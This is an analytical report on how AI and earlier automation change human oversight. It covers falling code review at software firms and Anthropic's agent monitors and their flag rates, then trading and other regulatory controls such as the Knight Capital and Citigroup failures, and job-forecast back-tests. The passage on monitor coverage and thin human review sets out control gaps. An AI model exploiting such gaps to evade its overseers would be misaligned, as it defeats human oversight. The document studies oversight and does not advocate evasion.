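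Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this AI caused, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46, though developers chose when to start and the size of the effect varies with the method. The requests also became larger, so engineers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

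The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Any review by software | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers per pull request fell by about half (1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 0.48), and so did the share of requests that got a written comment, roughly as Gan's checked-share formula predicts. The share that a person reviewed at all fell less, because reviewers approved more requests without comment. By the end, about 70% of the requests that a person reviewed were approved without comment, up from about 56%.

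Engineers still merged most requests, and the share they later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. Someone monitoring only merges and reversals would not have noticed that people were examining less of the code.

Evidence from public projects suggests that the heaviest users of AI receive the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For "fleet operators", the developers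 who use agents most heavily, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference predates AI.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that open-source teams closed most requests without explicit review when a person working with AI had made them. Requests from people who did not own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although outsiders probably know the code less well.

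### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, that means more than twice as much coding per release. Testing and decisions about what to ship may hold releases back, or some of the added code may do little that users need.

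Anthropic shows a similar gap between the volume of code and the pace of progress.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, April to June 2026 | 8 times | 2024 | Anthropic |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, July to September 2026 | More than 45 times | 2024 | Business Standard |
| Researchers' median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times | Working without AI | Anthropic |
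| Speed at which its models improve, October 2026 | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 | Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* |

The last row comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026, and its estimates of the acceleration range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

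Research can produce much more code without going much faster, because programming is only part of the work. If coding took half of a project's time and became 45 times faster, the whole project would go only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/45) = 1.96 times faster. People would then spend almost all their time on the other half, which includes choosing experiments and judging results. In Anthropic's study of its workforce, AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

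The workforce study also bears on who will do this judging in future. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the share of beginners among new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. Total headcount would not have shown this change, because the technical teams kept growing. Anthropic was expanding and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only cause.

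### The sector reading

AI's share of decisions in software, as in trading, depends on the size of the decisions counted. Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, far too many for people to take part in most of them. Measured by whole tasks, AI led about a quarter of the work but handled none of the measured areas alone.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of pull requests but commented on only 21%. Anthropic relies more on software to monitor its agents. One system checks every action before the agent takes it, and another reads records of the agents' work afterwards. The second system flags about 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every 1,000, and passes about 50 of those to monitoring staff. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week, of which the staff see about one in every one to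 two million. Engineers also check their own agents' work, but in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in their sessions could take more than half the working week.

People still choose the goals, but Claude has begun to influence the rules for its successors. Anthropic uses it to generate training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. The company also tested Claude's judgement on 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the person's choice with a model's suggestion. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test does not show whether researchers would know when to overrule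 the model.

The companies' managers can stop at least part of the work. In August 2026 OpenAI took a two-week break from a stage of training that prepares its latest models for release, and in September it announced a broader pause. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But competition limits how long managers are willing to stop. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as confirming that it will not slow down alone.

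Whether engineers could go back to writing code themselves is a separate question. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. An engineer who still reads code every day may quickly recover the ability to write it, but the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic is now many times what people used to write by hand.

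## Whether oversight rules kept people in control

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, their own managers decided how long to stop. Lawmakers have given managers less discretion in some sectors that automated earlier, where rules require companies to test their systems, let a person review certain decisions or keep a way to switch the systems off. Some of these rules are old enough for their effects to show.

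A rule can protect one part of decision authority and leave the others unprotected. A monitor should therefore check, for each rule, whether people still set the machine's instructions, still decide individual cases, and can still stop the machine or reverse what it did.

### Software that checks every order

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's own systems. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

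Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, brokers must check each order before it reaches the market and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that looks like a mistake. They must control these checks themselves instead of relying on their customers' assurances. They must also review the checks at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

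Software has to apply the limits that people choose. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that a broker may check an order by hand only if people handle it manually at every stage, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automated. A rule meant to give brokers back control over trading therefore requires them to delegate the checking of individual orders to software.

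Trading pauses also rely on limits that people set in advance. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US guide for investors, exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Each share also has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. No official has to approve a pause, but it gives people time to find out what is happening, which they did not have in the Flash Crash.

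The EU put more weight on what firms do before they let a program trade. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective controls. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. They must be able to handle twice their highest trading volume of the previous six months. They also need automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders, and must assess their own compliance and write a validation report once a year.

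RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which an earlier draft, *RTS 6* (2015), describes as a way to withdraw all or some of a firm's orders. For this to work, the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The traders in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not report to them must both watch trading as it happens.

A firm cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve each order. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, trading is still algorithmic when a computer determines the price, timing or size of an order and a trader then approves it.

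### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the Market Access Rule for about a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of that day's orders triggered it. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

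Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, but staff did not usually read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and could not block further orders. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. In one attempted fix, its technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse.

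Knight's managers had the legal right to stop the router, but the people watching did not know what was wrong and had no quick, agreed way to act. The company had also complied with the rule only superficially. According to the SEC (2013), its yearly review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router failed. In the 2012 certificate, the chief executive did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

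Ten years later, software at Citigroup blocked most of an order that a trader had entered by mistake. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader, based in London, wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains its fine, reports that the trader typed this value into the field for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

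A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. A second pop-up showed about $196 billion still to be sold, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's automatic limits held back about $418 billion of the order, or 94%. Blocks that no trader could override stopped $248 billion before the second pop-up appeared. The trading system then rejected about $7 billion and later suspended another $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

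The staff monitoring the trading did not stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had passed its duties to another desk, which escalated none of the 284 alerts it received. An independent control team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts. The team emailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

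Citigroup's managers had also neglected the limits they were responsible for setting. The New York desk had a block on the total value of a basket of shares from 2013, but the London desk had none. The limit on any single order was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. Citigroup had also loosened another control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and failed to review it afterwards. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

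Neither case supports relying on a person to monitor a fast automated system. Citigroup made a far larger mistake than Knight but lost about a tenth as much, mainly because it had automatic limits that Knight lacked. Its trading program also spread the sale over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel. People helped most by setting those limits beforehand, and the worst gaps were limits that nobody had set or checked.

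### What supervisors found later

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' checks on orders, following the 2022 crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with a trading error at Citigroup. ESMA found that most firms had such checks but applied and governed them differently, and not always robustly. Its February 2026 briefing, which it describes as non-binding, is meant to make supervision more consistent (ESMA, 2026).

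Several of its recommendations address the kinds of failure seen at Knight and Citigroup. A limit that a trader can override does not count as a hard block. Overriding a warning should take some effort, such as entering the order again. Firms should also compare the total of the small orders a program sends with the original order, a check that would have caught Knight's error within moments.

AI makes these rules harder to apply. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions it, although firms already use machine learning to produce the signals their programs trade on. If a firm retrains a model every week, each change may be too small to count as material, but after a year the model may behave very differently without having been fully tested. ESMA wants firms to guard against this and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that cannot do so has lost part of its power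 to set the rules, even if it still has a kill function.

The UK regulator's most recent check, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), was more reassuring about software than about the people overseeing it. All ten firms examined, which trade with their own money, had adequate checks on orders. But at some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, or nobody was clearly responsible for particular controls. Some firms that bought algorithms had a limited understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

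The review covered only ten firms and started from their own assessments. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows that the regulator required formal attestations of progress from two of them and had made no further data requests by September 2025. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports similar problems in its *Market Access Rule* guidance, including firms with unreasonable limits and firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked.

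### The right to complain to a person

In content moderation, EU law lets software decide first and gives the user a right to human involvement afterwards. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must accept complaints about its moderation decisions, free of charge, for at least six months. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Small companies are exempt. The wording still allows software to propose an outcome for an employee to confirm, so it does not guarantee that a person looks at each case closely.

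Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision.

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%. Outside dispute bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

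These reversals restored posts and accounts on a scale no live supervisor could match. But most decisions never reach this stage. The platforms reported 3.8 billion decisions in the six months to early September 2026. All complaints since 2024 equal only about 4% of that total, so the share of decisions that users contest is much lower. Most of the reported decisions concern product listings, and sellers may behave differently from people whose posts a platform removes.

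As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the reversal rate cannot be applied to the decisions nobody contested. It also doesn't show whether people or software corrected the mistakes. A platform could reverse millions of decisions by running a better classifier over them and asking staff to approve the results in bulk, and the total would look the same as if staff had reviewed each case.

### A translator for critical texts

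In the United States, a person must check some machine translations in health care before they are used. The Department of Health and Human Services set this requirement in a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The regulation applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

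The rule effectively makes post-editing compulsory for these texts. A hospital can use software to draft the Spanish version of a consent form, but a translator must review the draft before a patient receives it. The rule protects the translator's decision in each case but not the translator's pay or time, so a hospital could comply by paying for only a quick look at the draft.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set aside the regulation's provisions on gender identity and left the translation requirement in place. But a presidential order in March had already made English the official language and withdrawn an earlier order on services for people with limited English. In July the Justice Department had encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation to reduce costs.

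Enforcement depends partly on complaints, and a patient who cannot read the English original would struggle to notice that the translation is wrong. A hospital's records of who reviewed each text would be better evidence of compliance than the number of complaints.

### Reaching a human agent

Customer service laws protect customers' access to a person but still let a bot answer first. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 lets customers ask for a human agent and bars large companies from relying only on automated systems. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. They must also answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average, which makes it harder to offer a human agent but leave customers waiting for an hour.

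The EU has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance. Under a 2023 directive that has applied since June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The rule covers some of the conversations a lender such as Klarna has with customers, but not, for example, a dispute with an airline.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. The bill would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a US-based agent on request. It responds to concerns about both automation and jobs moving abroad, so support for it is not clear evidence that the public wants humans to make decisions.

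None of these measures specifies what the human agent may do. If a bot refuses a refund and the agent can only read out the bot's reasons, the customer has reached a person but still can't get the decision reversed. A useful test would be how often agents change a bot's decision after a customer asks for a human.

### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers every sector, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

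Because of the word "solely", companies could avoid the rule by having a person sign off on whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

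The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither the agency nor the lender would have had to answer for the decision, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. The test, as in ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading, is how far the machine determined the result. This test is hard to apply inside a company because it requires evidence of how often staff depart from the score.

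The EU's AI Act adds a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but its start has been delayed to December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Trading algorithms are not on the Act's high-risk list, although the EU reviews that list every year.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms, for example in criminal justice or welfare. Most assume that a person will notice when the algorithm is wrong. Green reviews research suggesting that people are bad at this, both deferring to faulty advice and overriding good advice, sometimes in ways that increase disparities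 between groups.

Green argues that a rule requiring people to check an algorithm makes matters worse if they cannot do the checking. It lets an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that an official has the last word, and lets the agency and the software's supplier blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

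The Knight and Citigroup cases support the first half of his argument, because trained staff with a strong financial motive still missed hundreds of warnings. His remedy is also similar to RTS 6, which requires tests before use and a yearly assessment. But the FCA's review shows that such oversight still needs people who understand the system, and Knight's yearly review shows that a firm can treat the assessment as a formality.

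The best reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain that a person may also take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, treat the individual affected with respect or be accountable for the result. They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking it through, and want laws to specify what the person is there to do.

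The complaint figures strengthen this reply. An employee monitoring mostly correct decisions has to find the mistakes without help, while one handling a complaint starts with a disputed case and often has information the software lacked. The platforms' 50 million reversals suggest that this kind of review can change results. Green's worry about legitimacy remains, however, because a company can cite its complaint system to defend software that makes too many mistakes.

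### What the rules kept and when they came

| Rule | Who sets the machine's instructions | Who decides single cases | Who can stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Brokers and their customers, within the broker's limits | Software | Software blocks orders; the broker can change the limits |
| EU RTS 6 | Trading firms, after testing | Software | Software blocks orders; staff must have a kill function |
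| DSA Article 20 | Platforms | Usually software | Staff supervise complaints; outside bodies advise |
| US health translation rule | Software developers | A translator, for critical texts | The translator, before a patient sees the text |
| Spanish customer service law | Companies | Often a bot | A human agent, if the company gives that agent the power |
| GDPR Article 22 | Companies | A person, with exceptions | The person affected can contest the decision |

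In trading and moderation, lawmakers did not require people to decide each case, but tried to keep them in charge of setting limits and reversing decisions. This was partly because nobody could approve each order when a program sends 1,000 a second. The translation rule could require human review of each critical document because a hospital has far fewer of these than an exchange has orders. GDPR Article 22 also makes human decisions the default, but its exceptions allow many companies to automate decisions and offer a review afterwards.

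The powers people still hold over automated systems are weaker in practice than in the rules. Firms can set limits and then forget them, as Citigroup did, or lose the staff who understand them. A right to reverse a decision is of little use to people who never learn that software made it. The power to stop a system has held up best where software applies a limit automatically, but this means that part of that power is now automated too.

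Regulators usually acted after a failure. US exchanges adopted market-wide pauses after the crash of 1987 and single-stock pauses after the Flash Crash. ESMA's briefing came almost four years after Citigroup's mistake. The Market Access Rule is a partial exception, since the SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it six months after the crash.

Adopting rules early was not enough to keep people in control. The Market Access Rule was in force when Knight's controls failed, and the rules on trading algorithms were in force when Citigroup's did. The EU banned some purely automated decisions in a 1995 directive, long before most companies could make them with AI, but the Court of Justice did not decide until 2023 whether a credit score counted as one. For much of that time, a monitor who recorded only that the ban existed would have overstated how much human control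 it protected.

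## Bank tellers and other cases where early signs misled

A ban that existed only on paper could make human control look safer than it was, and job figures have misled people just as badly. A back-test, which applies a forecasting method to past cases with known outcomes, can show how. Here it compares what people concluded from early evidence about a machine with what later happened. The best-known cases are famous partly because the forecasts failed, so they show how early signs mislead but not how often.

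### Cash machines and the tellers who stayed

The first cash machine in the US appeared in 1969. Many bankers feared that they would have to lay off tellers and close branches, according to ATM Marketplace, a trade website. Lewis (2026) reports in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* that the number of tellers instead rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the best-known explanation. Cash machines took over withdrawals and deposits, so each branch needed fewer staff. In the average urban market, tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, raising the number of urban branches by 43%. Together, these changes would have reduced the number of urban tellers by only about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

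This explains why teller jobs did not collapse, but not why the national total grew. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to make up for the loss completely. The calculation also assumes that cash machines led to all the new branches, although deregulation helped banks to expand too, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. Suppose the number of branches would have grown by 20% without cash machines. The city would have had 120 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,400 tellers, and the machines would have eliminated 23% of those jobs.

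Bessen also argued that tellers' remaining work became more valuable because they could get to know customers and sell them financial services. He concluded that technology was mostly moving workers into different jobs. Others used the case the same way. When President Obama implied that cash machines had cost tellers their jobs, ATM Marketplace replied that teller numbers had grown from 453,150 in 1999 to 556,320 in 2010. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) still presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived the robot designed to replace them.

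A cash machine checks the card, the PIN and the balance, then pays out or refuses, as a teller used to do. This delegation did not appear in the employment figures.

### What phones did to the branch

Every year from 2010 on, banks closed more branches than they opened. Narayanan and colleagues report that the total fell by about 20,000 from a peak of more than 90,000.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that cash machines automated some of the tellers' tasks but left the branch in place, whereas mobile banking removed the need for the branch. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, makes a similar argument, noting that the share of bank customers who said they banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. He adds that a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink helped make fully digital banking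 possible.

Estimates of the fall in teller jobs differ widely. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, finds a much smaller fall than Oks does. The fall calculated from the official figures, which come from ATM Marketplace for 2010 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* for 2025, is between their two estimates.

| Count | 2010 | Latest | Change |
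|---|---|---|---|
| Oks, full-time tellers | 332,000 | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, all teller jobs | 556,320 | 339,200 (2025) | −39% |
| Kiernan, all teller jobs | About 485,000, implied by the other figures | More than 340,000 | Nearly −30% |

Oks counts only full-time tellers, so his totals should be lower, and they would fall faster if banks had replaced full-time jobs with part-time ones. But this cannot fully explain the difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says most tellers work full time, which implies at least 170,000 full-time tellers in 2025, more than Oks counts for 2022. The figures therefore probably come from different surveys or define a teller differently. Kiernan's total is close to the official one for 2025, but her percentage implies a lower starting point in 2010.

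Changing job titles also make the teller count harder to interpret. Kiernan describes new "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who sell products as well as serving customers. A teller who moves into one of these jobs drops out of the teller count but may still sit at the same counter. These jobs partly support Bessen's point about personal service, but their typical pay has fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000.

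Branch closures explain only part of the decline. If the number of branches fell by about 22% and each had kept the same number of tellers, teller jobs would also have fallen by about 22%, not by the official 39%. The remaining branches must therefore employ about a fifth fewer tellers on average. Fewer visits could account for this, but so could better cash machines, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to take over tasks such as issuing debit cards.

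Phones may also not be the main reason for the closures. Narayanan and colleagues emphasise how profitable a branch's deposits are, because customers who move their money whenever another bank offers a better interest rate are expensive to keep. In recent years, banks closed about 5% of branches a year where customers were most sensitive to rates, and less than 2% where they were less sensitive. The two explanations are hard to separate because younger, better-educated customers tend both to compare rates and to use banking apps. The COVID-19 pandemic also sped up the closures, with more than 4,000 in 2020.

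Schickling concludes that AI is still closer to its cash-machine phase than to its mobile-banking phase, because employment in the occupations most exposed to it has generally kept pace with employment in other occupations. That may be right, but we can't infer from it how long the phase will last. In 2009, a year before the number of bank branches began to fall, someone could have concluded the same about tellers.

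### Telephone operators

Early signs that telephone operators would lose their jobs to automation proved correct, but they were misleading about the timing. Operators used to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1919 AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, began replacing them with mechanical switches that let customers dial for themselves. By 1940 it had mechanised more than half of the network, one city at a time.

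Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when each city changed over, then compared cities that had changed with similar ones that had not. After the change, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. Someone who had studied the earliest cities could have predicted what would happen to operators in later ones, because the same kind of machine was replacing the same task everywhere.

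The cities that automated their telephone exchanges first would have been a poor guide to young women's employment as a whole. Women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because work for typists, secretaries and restaurant staff grew. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand. Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working, and those who were had more often moved to lower-paid occupations. Anyone tracking only young women's employment rate would have missed this harm.

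The timing was much harder to predict. At a congressional hearing in 1940, a speaker warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, was mechanized in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, find that one of the main reasons AT&T took so long to replace its operators was that they were involved in almost everything the company did, including billing, pricing and customer relations. AT&T had to adapt the rest of its business to mechanical switches, and the switches to its business. This helps to explain why it started 30 years after mechanical switching was invented in 1889.

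Mechanical switching was also worth much less in small places. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has nearly 50 million possible connections between pairs of customers, whereas one with 500 has about 125,000. Mechanical switches saved money mainly by handling this complexity, so rural exchanges were not mechanised until the equipment improved or their towns grew. Even a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the warning in 1940. AT&T had taken about 20 years to mechanise the first half of the network, and the same pace would have put the end at about 1960. That is still 18 years too early, because AT&T had mechanised the easiest and most profitable exchanges first.

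### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Image-recognition software was improving rapidly, and he expected it to outperform radiologists within five to ten years. A paper in a leading radiology journal predicted that the specialty might disappear within a few years.

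The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) checked Hinton's forecast against American Medical Association records. The US had 36,493 radiologists working mainly in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, but it had been falling gradually since 2014. These counts rule out an immediate collapse, but they cover only the first three years of a forecast that ran to 2026, so they cannot show whether it was wrong over the whole period.

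The forecast generalized from one task to the whole job. Research papers showed software matching doctors at reading images, but radiologists do a wide variety of diagnostic and related work. Demand for them also depends on the age of the population and on what insurers pay for scans. If medical schools and hospitals had followed the advice, the mistake would have taken years to correct because radiologists take years to train.

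The number of radiologists is also a poor indicator of whether radiologists or software interpret the scans. To find that out, a monitor would need to know how often radiologists examine a scan before seeing the software's answer, and how often they disagree with that answer.

### The occupations at risk

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Bessen objected that a job does not necessarily disappear when computers can do some of its tasks. The risk ratings measured what computers might be able to do, but many people took them as a forecast of job losses.

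The Bureau of Labor Statistics checked the job growth of 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had named as vulnerable. Together, they grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. This is only a partial test of Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings, because the occupations were examples from several authors instead of the whole high-risk list, and half the period had passed before the ratings appeared. A full test would compare every occupation rated high-risk with those rated low-risk over the same later years. It would not measure how well the ratings match the places where firms now use AI agents.

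The official projections made in 2008 were almost exactly right for the group, at 7.8%, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Freight, stock and warehouse labourers | −0.8% | 27.5% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | 8.1% | −20.5% |
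| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Some of the occupations shrank for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the loss of programming jobs mostly to companies moving work abroad, and the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to caller ID and do-not-call registries. Someone who predicted in 2008 that speech software would halve the number of telemarketers would have been right about the number but not the cause, and could have drawn a false conclusion about other jobs that involve talking to customers.

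Early signs for customer service jobs were also reassuring. After a decade of growth, customer service representatives held about 3.0 million jobs in 2019, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected that number to fall only to 2.96 million by 2029. By 2024 it was already about 2.8 million. AI may not be the cause, since the pandemic and offshoring also affected this work, but the earlier growth was a poor predictor of the next five years.

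### Which errors a monitor could have avoided

False reassurance is the error of treating a delay as a permanent result. Nobody could have predicted the smartphone from Bessen's figures, which end in 2004, but they did show that teller jobs depended on banks continuing to open branches. A monitor who tracked the number of branches could have withdrawn the reassuring lesson within a few years of 2010, well before Brookings repeated it in 2019. Weaving is a similar case. Bessen points out that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, while factory weaving jobs increased because demand for cloth grew so much. Between 1999 and 2018, however, the number of Americans operating weaving and knitting machines fell by 73%, partly because of foreign competition. Today's equivalent may be warehouse work, where online shopping has so far created more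 jobs than robots have removed, so the condition to watch is whether online shopping keeps growing.

False alarms are the easiest to avoid, because a monitor can compare a forecast with how quickly occupations have shrunk before. Only 9% of US jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank by at least 25% a decade through 2018. A forecast that nearly half of all jobs will disappear within 20 years implies a sharp break with that record, so it needs strong evidence. AI may bring such a break, but good results on a test of one task are not enough to show that it has begun.

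Errors in predicting the speed of automation are only partly avoidable. A monitor could have used the time it took to automate the first half of the telephone network to reject the claim that the rest would take a few years. But this method assumes that the remaining cases resemble the first ones, and it fails badly when early growth has a temporary cause, as with high-frequency traders, whose share of the stock market stopped rising after 2009.

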